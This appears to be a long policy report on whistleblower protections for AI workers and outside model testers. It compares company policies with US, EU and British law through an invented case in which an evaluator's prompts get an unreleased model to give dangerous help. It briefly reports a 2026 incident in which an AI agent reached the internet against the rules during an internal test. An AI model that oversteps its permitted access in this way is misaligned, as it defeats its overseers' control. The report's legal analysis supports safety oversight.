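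xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. In late 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that its policy covered breaches of law, allowed anonymous reports without specifying any technical protection, and set no deadlines. The evaluator's concern would fall outside it. Mistral, the French developer, has stated only that it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel for "potential issues or fraud concerns".

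### How the two nonprofits rate the policies

AIWI's levels measure how much a company has published. At Level 0, the company discloses that a policy exists. At Level 1, outsiders can read the policy, and at Level 2, the company also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports and their outcomes. AIWI's *AI Companies* warns that a company with a poor policy can still rate highly for transparency, so reaching Level 1 only means that others can judge the policy.

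The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) is an attempt to judge the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies. The institute scores 29 items from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' own survey answers, and gives zero where it has no information. The scores below are from late 2025.

| Company | AIWI level (transparency) | Quality score, late 2025 | Quality score, July 2026 |
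|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 (probably out of date) | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 0 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | 0 | no score | 0.5 |

Anthropic's Level 0 is probably out of date, because AIWI itself wrote in December 2025 that only four of the six companies still had no published policy.

The quality scores separate the top four companies from xAI and Mistral, but they can't be used to rank the top three. Google's score rose by 0.7 although Google reported no change. The Future of Life Institute also gives OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, which OpenAI's policy clearly offers. The overall score is the average of five category averages, so full marks on that item would raise OpenAI from 5.4 to about 5.6. A larger error in OpenAI's favor is that it gets full marks for acknowledging reports and giving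 feedback on time, although those deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct. A safety researcher might prefer to give zeros for those items, which would lower OpenAI's score to about 4.6.

AIWI has also assessed the content of OpenAI's policy, separately from its levels. It finds that the January version significantly or partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and considers it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier developer. AIWI also credits the new deadlines, but does not mention that safety concerns have none. Its most serious remaining criticism is that OpenAI does not say its promise against retaliation binds it beyond what the law already requires. Most American technology workers have contracts that let the employer dismiss them at any time, so an employee who relied on the promise might find that a court would not enforce it.

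A company can also have a good written policy and a bad record. Meta's quality score, which measures only the policy, more than doubled in about eight months while the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The institute's reviewers marked Meta down for this contradiction in their overall governance grade.

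### Ten days in the channel

Suppose the developer in the invented case has adopted OpenAI's January policy word for word. It is Monday, and the release is on Thursday of next week.

- Monday, ten days left. The evaluator files a safety concern through the anonymous line, attaches the logs of all twenty attempts, and asks whether anyone has run the same prompts with the launch filters on.
- Wednesday, eight days left. An acknowledgement would be due today if this were a misconduct report. For a safety concern nothing is due.
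- Thursday and Friday. Compliance looks for an expert. The engineers who built the filters know most about them, but they are busy with the launch and have a stake in it. Someone from another project agrees to help and needs access to the model.
- The second Monday, three days left. The expert runs the prompts 200 times with the filters on. If none succeeded, the true rate for those prompts would very probably be below 1.5%, and the managers would have a good answer. But several do succeed. Compliance can now inform senior leadership, which set the date, or the board committee, which has no deadline for meeting.
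- Thursday. The committee has not met, and the company releases the model.

If the evaluator had filed a misconduct report instead, the update would be due on day 30, almost three weeks after customers began using the model. Under the timetable Google DeepMind described, the acknowledgement could arrive on the second Monday and the outcome 80 days after the release.

The decisive test takes a day or two, so most of the delay comes from finding someone to run it and someone to act on the result. A faster channel would acknowledge the report on Monday, appoint a reviewer from a standing list on Tuesday, have the test results by Thursday and require a written decision on Friday. If nobody has decided by then, the company should automatically postpone the release. Under OpenAI's policy, a delay in the review favours the managers, who can keep their release date by doing nothing. Automatic postponement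 would give them a reason to answer quickly.

### Whether a formal channel displaces open argument

Some people object that a formal channel will damage the ordinary technical debate that safety work depends on. A manager can tell a critic to file a report, colleagues may start to treat disagreement as an accusation, and an investigator may ask for secrecy just when more people should be looking at the data. OpenAI argues that staff are often best off raising safety concerns in normal meetings, since judging those concerns takes a lot of context. Transformer raises another concern, from the executives' side, that protecting whistleblowers could make a company unmanageable.

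The objection is right that the evaluator should argue with the managers first, which the evaluator did. A colleague who knows the filters could settle the question in an afternoon, while a compliance officer would need a week to understand it.

AI staff show little sign of using formal channels too readily. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors and found that many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One wrote that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. AIWI campaigns for better channels and its respondents chose to take part, so these answers may not be typical. James Ball, the journalist who wrote Transformer's article, has worked with many whistleblowers and says they usually raise a concern informally, more than once, before they use an official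 channel.

Some evidence also suggests that heavy use of a channel is healthy. A 2020 study from George Washington University, which AIWI cites, examined nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. The reports may not have caused this, because a well-run company could both attract reports and avoid fines. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent reporting means a company is in trouble.

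A warning can also fail to reach the right leaders when nobody is suppressing discussion. OpenAI's staff were apparently free to talk about the May warning, and it still did not reach those leaders. A formal channel would have given staff a person whose job was to pass the warning on, though it would have helped only if someone had used it.

A company can reduce the damage the objection predicts. It can keep the technical question open for discussion during the review and make only the reporter's identity secret. It can forbid managers to answer a technical point by referring the critic to the hotline. Anthropic's informal inquiries may also help, since an employee can ask, without accusing anyone, whether something would be a breach. The evaluator could have used one on the first Monday to ask whether the framework requires a test with the filters on.

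## What United States law protects

The evaluator in the hypothetical case has now used the company's channel, and the release is going ahead. The next step would be to tell someone outside the company. Whether US law protects the evaluator in doing so depends on where they work, who employs them, and whether they can point to a broken law or only to a danger. A California law comes closest to fitting the case.

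### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer", defined as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. Outsiders can't always tell which companies qualify, because developers often keep their computing figures private. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. That count is almost a year old. Staff can tell more easily whether their employer qualifies, because a frontier developer must notify covered employees of their rights.

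The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after a loss of control, and thefts of model weights that cause injury or property damage. LawAI notes that the scope of the phrase is unclear. A broad reading would include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of weights, while a narrow one would include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. Evaluators who test models for dangerous behaviour have a good claim to be covered.

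A covered employee may report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. They need reasonable cause to believe that what the developer is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

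- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

In the invented case, the law's protection depends heavily on what kind of help the model gave. If it gave expert help with a biological weapon, the evaluator could probably report it. If it helped a person plan a cyberattack, the danger would fall outside the definition, however large, because a human was in charge. The law also excludes information already available online in much the same form, and the managers might argue that this covers the model's answers.

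The warning OpenAI staff had in May 2026 fits the definition somewhat better, because an agent had reached the internet against the rules. An employee who reported it would still have needed good reason to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reports a breach of the law's own safety rules, and this protection may prove more useful. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework. A large developer that skips a test promised in its framework therefore breaks California law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the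 state's general whistleblower law, protects any employee who reports such a breach to a government agency or a manager, because it covers reports of violations of any law.

A covered employee may report under SB 53 to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list excludes journalists and outside safety groups, even when the danger is imminent. LawAI also doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to intervene if a report describes a danger but no violation. From January 2027 the attorney general must produce a yearly anonymised summary of these reports, which should roughly show how often staff use the law.

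Large frontier developers must also run an internal reporting process that covered employees can use anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. These duties go further than OpenAI's published policy on safety concerns. They would not help the evaluator much, since the first monthly update could arrive almost three weeks after the release.

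LawAI notes that SB 53 lets employees use the internal process if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but protects them against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the process correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them. The law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify them.

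An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and, if they win, ask for their legal fees. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. While the case continues, the court can issue a temporary order against the company, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten other employees. An appeal does not suspend that order. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI calls meagre, so the lawsuit is probably the greater risk to the company.

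### How SB 53 became narrower

Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines and limited protection to "covered employees". The state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. It is unclear who asked for contractors to be removed. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he could not recall many of the details. His spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

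The cut in SB 53's coverage matters most for outside testers. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that independent evaluation organisations are best placed to oversee models because they don't have a developer's conflicting incentives. If a developer ignores their findings, a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from going to its board or a regulator, and SB 53 does not protect them.

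Some of the other criticism goes too far. The Public Press reported that SB 53 does not protect anyone before harm occurs, but the text plainly protects a covered employee who reports a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. The mistake may come from the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires actual harm. That definition determines which employees the law covers, not which dangers they may report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The law requires reasonable cause, not proof. Still, LawAI agrees with the gist of her complaint, because the size of a new kind of risk is very hard to estimate and an employee who can't tell whether it passes the threshold may decide to say nothing.

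Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He told the Public Press that if too many people qualify, far more might use the protection unfairly, and that the developers had serious concerns about their trade secrets. Wiener defended SB 53 as novel because it protects reports of unsafe practices that may be legal.

Wiener is right that California's general law covers only violations, but New York already protected reports of danger. The trade-secret argument is weak because SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company, and it exempts those reports from public records requests. A contractor who went to the attorney general would reveal no more to the public than an employee would. Gandhi's worry about numbers is stronger, since contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies, but the reasonable-cause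 test would already deny protection to careless or malicious reports.

### New York's general law and the RAISE Act

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers private employers in every industry. It protects a person who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of casualties, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough. It also covers former employees and individual independent contractors.

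The employee can report to a supervisor or to a public body, including a legislature. Before going to a public body, the employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, with exceptions such as imminent danger. The evaluator has already told the managers, so would meet this condition. However, the law mainly helps people who work in New York, so an evaluator in San Francisco probably could not use it.

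New York also has a frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. According to the Public Press, the state will rely on its general law to protect AI whistleblowers. The RAISE Act still helps them indirectly by giving developers new legal duties. Once a duty applies, the general law, section 740, protects an employee who reports a breach of it.

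### Sarbanes-Oxley and companies with public shares

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. Section 806 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds, or violations of SEC rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that staff of publicly traded companies with AI products may qualify for this protection. They can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. The section does not cover reports of danger alone, so the evaluator would have to connect the six successes to something the company told its investors.

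That connection is easier to make once a developer sells shares to the public, because it must then publish regular reports on its business and main risks. If one of those reports misdescribed the company's safety testing, an evaluator could report a possible fraud on shareholders, provided the matter was important enough to affect an investor's decision. Section 806 starts to apply when the company registers its shares or must file these reports, so a developer that has only announced a plan to sell shares is not yet covered. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are already covered, although American courts have generally refused to apply the section to people who work abroad, as many of Google DeepMind's staff do.

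The section now protects more employees than it did in 2002. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Labor Department's narrow readings led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that it also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The two whistleblowers in that case worked for private firms that managed mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees of their own, so a narrower reading would have protected almost nobody in a position to report fraud in them.

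Gitau and colleagues see a direct analogy with AI evaluators, who also examine a company that does not employ them. The analogy is limited because the whistleblowers in *Lawson* were suing their own employers. A tester dismissed by their own organisation could rely on the ruling, but it is much less clear that the ruling would help if the developer stopped sending models to that organisation. Many testing arrangements are also unpaid partnerships, and a court might not regard an unpaid partner as a contractor. In any case, the tester would still have to be reporting fraud.

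Debates about AI rarely mention another federal statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712. It protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials. A similar statute covers Defense Department contractors, and in 2025 the department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Gitau and colleagues cite section 4712 as a model for protecting evaluators, but a developer's employees might already be able to use it. It is unclear how closely the danger must relate to the government's contract. Most of the other wrongs the statute lists concern contracts or public money, so a court might not extend it to dangers from a model that the developer sells to consumers.

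### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley's bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, 2025), would give AI workers one federal rule covering two subjects. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. The second is an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

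Under the bill, a whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief in what they report. The bill sets no minimum for casualties or computing power, and it covers employees in any job. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone in the company with authority to act. LawAI finds that the bill meets almost all the criteria the group had set out for an AI whistleblower law.

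Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" in cases about government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The whistleblower, the chief of the US Park Police, had warned that too few officers were patrolling a busy road, and the court accepted that as a danger even though nobody could predict a particular accident. The evaluator could make a similar argument, because the release is ten days away and the possible harm is severe. Likelihood is the weak point, because it depends on how well the filters work and how many people would misuse the model.

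Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". The existing law for government employees has no such requirement, and they fear that a company could defend itself by citing almost any response, however cosmetic. In the invented case, the managers would cite the launch filters. The problem is real but perhaps smaller than they suggest, because the bill's reasonable-belief standard seems to apply to the company's response as well as to the danger. An evaluator who had asked for a test of the filters and received no answer could reasonably believe that the response was inadequate. Deleting the phrase would still be simpler, and the first whistleblowers would not have to establish its meaning in court.

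The bill covers independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for work. A freelance red-teamer whom the developer pays directly would qualify. An employee of METR or Apollo would be protected from retaliation by METR or Apollo, but not by the developer, which does not pay them. Gitau and colleagues propose extending the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and extending the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence that person's work through a contract. These changes would cover the tester in the invented case.

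Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. A successful whistleblower would get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the whistleblower into arbitration first.

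The bill borrows its Labor Department procedure from an aviation statute that gives employees only 90 days to complain. Unless Congress adds a separate deadline, an employee who misses that one could also lose the chance to sue, even though the bill allows up to six years, and perhaps longer in some circumstances, for the court action.

The bill's remedies also leave out some of what AI staff could lose. The bill does not mention shares, although Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. It also does not mention immigration status, although many AI workers would lose their right to stay in the country if they lost their jobs. It has no equivalent of California's temporary court orders. Its definition of an "AI violation" covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so a report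 that a developer had broken SB 53 would qualify only if it also described a danger or a security lapse.

S.1792 went to the Senate's labour committee the day it was introduced, and PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an undated bill tracker, still lists it there. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

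### The defence bill and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to enact nearly identical protections faster by proposing them as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. S.1792 already covered independent contractors when Grassley introduced it, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors.

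The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, but it is not confirmed that the text includes the amendment. The committee's announcement does not mention it, and none of the nine division titles in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) refers to AI, though the last division, "Other Matters", covers miscellaneous subjects. There is some reason to doubt that the amendment was included, because the negotiators worked from the version the Senate committee approved on 16 June and the version the House passed in July. Two senators proposed the amendment later, so the negotiators would probably have had to add it themselves. Even if they did, the bill was not yet law on 8 December.

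The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan proposal, was still a draft in August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues say it shares several features with Grassley's bill, including the reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and a ban on forced arbitration. They consider Grassley's bill stronger and call the draft a step forward only "to an extent".

Federal action could also remove protection. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and Ganz and Koch warn that a federal moratorium on state AI laws would take away insiders' right to speak up. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. The order cannot repeal SB 53, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could make the law unenforceable. New York's section 740 is probably safer because it is a general employment law that does not mention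 AI.

### The invented case under each law

The table assumes that the evaluator and the tester each report the danger before the release, to a government body that can receive reports under the law in question. Neither can yet name a law that has been broken. The tester is an employee of an outside testing organisation.

| Law and status | Does it protect a report of danger alone? | Evaluator | Contracted tester |
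|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Probably protected if the model gave expert help with a mass-casualty weapon; not if it helped a person plan a cyberattack | Not protected |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 (in force) | No | Protected only after identifying a suspected violation, such as a breach of the developer's published framework | Same condition, and only against the testing organisation |
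| New York Labor Law 740 (in force) | Yes | Probably protected if working in New York | Probably not, because the danger comes from the developer's practices and not from their own employer's |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 (in force) | No | Protected only if the developer is publicly traded and seems to have misled investors | Same condition, and mainly against the testing organisation |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 and its Pentagon equivalent (in force) | Yes, but the danger may have to relate to a federal contract | Possibly protected if the developer is a federal contractor | Possibly, if the testing organisation is a federal contractor or subcontractor |
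| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792 (proposal) | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Would probably be protected | Would be protected against the testing organisation, but not against the developer |
| June 2026 defence-bill amendment (proposal, not confirmed in the final text) | Nearly the same test as S.1792 | Probably as under S.1792 | Probably as under S.1792 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Depends on the final wording | Uncertain | Uncertain |

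The evaluator can improve these odds by looking for a violation before reporting. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate when it decides to release a model. The evaluator can compare that description with what the managers did. If the framework commits the developer to a test with the filters on and nobody ran one, the evaluator can report a violation as well as a danger. The law would then protect the report even if the danger proved to be below the catastrophic threshold.

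The tester could make the same comparison but would still have little protection against the developer. It may be safer for the tester to give the results to a covered employee, such as the evaluator, who can include them in a protected report, if the testing agreement allows the two to talk. Apollo's terms at OpenAI, for instance, restrict such conversations.

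## What European Union and British law protects

American law gives the contracted tester in the hypothetical case almost no protection against the developer. European Union law gives testers much more, provided the report concerns a breach of EU law. British law protects people who report danger even when nobody has broken a law, but mainly against their own employer.

### How the Whistleblower Directive works

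The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that every member state had to put into its own law by December 2021. To be protected, a report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive lists, such as product safety, public health, data protection or the security of computer networks. Conduct that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose also counts, as does a breach that is very likely to happen. The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it.

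A whistleblower can start with the company or go straight to a national authority. A company with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days, and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. An authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Feedback means telling the whistleblower what the recipient has done or plans to do, and why. In its published policy, OpenAI promises less than this for safety concerns.

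A person who goes public keeps the protection in any of these situations:

- They have reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action by the deadline.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or would probably not get the breach dealt with.

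Koivula and Koch, in a guide for the Future of Life Institute, suggest that an unanswered internal report is enough to meet the first condition. The Directive also requires a report to an authority, so someone who relied on the guide could go public too early.

In the invented case, no feedback deadline would expire before the release, so the whistleblower would probably have to justify a public warning by arguing that the danger is imminent. That argument is fairly strong if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards, but weaker if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can add filters or withdraw it.

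### Contractors, suppliers and testing groups

The Directive covers employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and former staff. It also covers anyone who works under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. The breach can be in another organisation that the person reporting it deals with through work, as when a contracted tester finds a problem at a developer.

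The ban on retaliation also protects the organisation the reporter works for. It forbids companies from cancelling a contract for goods or services, causing a loss of business or blacklisting someone across an industry because of a report. If a developer cancelled a European testing group's contract after one of the group's staff reported a breach, the group could have a claim. A developer would more likely decline to send the group its next model. The Directive doesn't list this as an example of retaliation, but it bans retaliation in any form, and a group that stops receiving models has arguably lost business.

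The Directive also shifts the burden of proof. A whistleblower must show that they made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the company must prove that it had justified grounds. A developer that dropped a tester soon after a report would therefore need evidence of another reason, such as an earlier plan to change evaluators. California's SB 53 does not create this presumption.

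No contract can waive these rights or force a future dispute about them into arbitration. A reporter is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

Outside testers have one disadvantage compared with employees, because a company must open its internal reporting channel to its own workers but may exclude contractors and other outsiders. An excluded tester would have to report to an authority.

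### Article 87 of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act (the full text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). It took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, AI workers could rely on the Directive only if their report also fell within an older area such as product safety. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive already covered breaches of it.

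The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. It did not change Article 87, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the August date. But it reduced what people can report for now, because it postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

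Article 55 imposes the duties most useful to the evaluator. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model has such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer must test such a model adversarially, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer that releases a model without dealing with a serious known risk may be breaking the law, so the evaluator could report the danger as a breach. The managers would again point to the launch filters, but the evaluator would need only reasonable grounds to think them inadequate.

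Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether a report about risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model would qualify for this protection. The warning inside OpenAI in May 2026 concerned an agent in an internal test, so a European employee who reported the same concern might not have been protected even if Article 87 had already applied.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool is for people professionally connected to providers of these models or of other AI systems the office supervises. That includes employees and contractors, and probably contracted testers.

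Reporters can write in any EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. A secure inbox lets the office ask them questions without learning who they are. AIWI says that only three staff members receive reports and that they need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI had a small part in drafting the tool's policies, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify how well these protections work in practice.

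Pingen (2026) reports in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and gives feedback on any action within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI adds that the office refers cases outside its remit to national channels. In the invented case, the evaluator might hear by the release date that the report had arrived, but probably not whether the office would take it up.

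The Omnibus has strengthened the office's powers to investigate AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order the company to explain a system and keep documents. It can also inspect premises, but only in the EU, and most frontier developers do their main work elsewhere.

The tool accepts some reports for which the Directive gives no protection. AIWI quotes an invitation to report "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they break the Act. A person who reports such an activity without reasonable grounds to suspect a breach could have no protection if the company found out. It is safer to identify the duty in the AI Act that the company seems to have broken.

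An independent researcher with no professional tie to the provider would have to use the European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details. Organisations may also file complaints there, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

### Differences between member states

A whistleblower who suffers retaliation usually sues under national law, and some national laws are weaker than the Directive. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had adopted a law implementing the Directive by July 2025, but that a 2024 Commission review found shortcomings in several of these laws, including in the subjects they cover and their protection against retaliation. Member states may decide whether their authorities must accept anonymous reports.

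The AI Act may add to these differences. The EU added the Digital Markets Act to the Directive's annex of covered legislation when it passed that law, but for the AI Act it relied on Article 87 alone. A national law that copied the annex might leave out the AI Act until the country updates that law, and a court would have to decide whether Article 87 still protects people who report breaches of the Act.

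Ireland matters because several American developers have their European headquarters there. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not designated a recipient for AI reports, but staff could report to its Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

The guide also suggests that reporting to a national authority will probably give stronger protection than reporting to an EU body. But the Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection, on the same conditions, as people who report to national authorities. The guide's advice may still be sensible in a country that has not properly written that rule into its own law.

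### A tester in the United States

Suppose the tester in the invented case lives in California, works for an American testing group, and examines an American developer's model that is also on sale in Europe. The AI Act applies to the developer because it covers companies that sell models in the EU, wherever they are based. The tester can therefore report a breach through the AI Office's tool.

But protection from retaliation depends on the tester's working relationship, not on where the developer sells the model. Koivula and Koch say that testers are protected only if EU law governs that relationship. This would include people of any citizenship who work in the EU under a foreign contract or abroad under an EU employment contract. The Californian tester fits neither case and would almost certainly have no protection under the Directive. AIWI reaches the same conclusion about employees in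 California.

American law gives the tester little additional protection. SB 53 does not protect reports to the AI Office, and the federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, so the tester could face a trade-secret claim for sending the office test logs. AIWI suggests that American insiders may still qualify for the SEC's protection if the company misled shareholders, but this requires a separate procedure. Otherwise the tester has to rely on anonymity.

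If the same tester worked from California under an Irish employment contract with a European testing group, they would have a claim in principle, but it might be hard to enforce against a developer with no European office.

### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain left the EU before the Directive's deadline and relies on its own older law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblower protection to the Employment Rights Act 1996 in England, Scotland and Wales, according to the government-commissioned review *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so this law covers many frontier AI staff.

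Only a "worker" can claim under the Act. The term includes employees, most agency staff, and people who personally do work for a company that is not their client or customer. It generally leaves out volunteers, job applicants and people who are genuinely in business for themselves. An employee of a British testing group is that group's worker rather than the developer's, so the Act does not stop the developer from punishing them. An embedded assessor may have a better argument, because the Act can treat someone supplied by a third party as a worker of the company that largely sets their terms. The developer would answer that the assessor works for the testing group and is there only to examine the developer.

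According to the government's guidance, *Whistleblowing*, a worker making a protected disclosure must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and that it shows a type of wrongdoing listed in the Act. The original list covers crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, and attempts to conceal any of these.

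Danger to health or safety is a separate item on the list, so an evaluator in London would not have to identify a broken law or foresee 50 casualties. The danger can also arise abroad. The evaluator must reasonably believe that the danger exists or is "likely", so a warning about a severe but improbable harm might not be protected. Six successes in twenty attempts would probably be enough for a model with many users, unless the evaluator had good reason to think the filters worked.

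### Who can receive a British report

A worker can most easily make a protected disclosure to their employer or a lawyer. They can also go to a "prescribed person", a body the government has listed for particular subjects. The list is in a 2014 order, and many of the listed bodies are regulators that can investigate and take enforcement action, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*. The worker must reasonably believe that the matter falls within the body's listed subjects and that the information is substantially true.

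The established list includes no regulator for frontier AI. The Information Commissioner can receive reports about personal data, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can receive them about online safety. The Health and Safety Executive's entry includes dangers to the public from people's work. An evaluator might argue that this covers the release of a dangerous model, but the agency mostly deals with physical workplaces. The UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026) was due to change the list again, but it is not confirmed whether the order adds a recipient for frontier AI.

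The AI Security Institute would understand the evaluator's report best, but it is not a regulator and was not on the established list. To tell the institute, METR or a newspaper, the evaluator would have to meet much stricter conditions. They must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. They must also usually have raised the matter before, or reasonably fear retaliation or a cover-up. The law drops the last requirement for exceptionally serious wrongdoing. The evaluator has already told the managers, which helps, but a tribunal could still decide that the disclosure was unreasonable.

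### British reform

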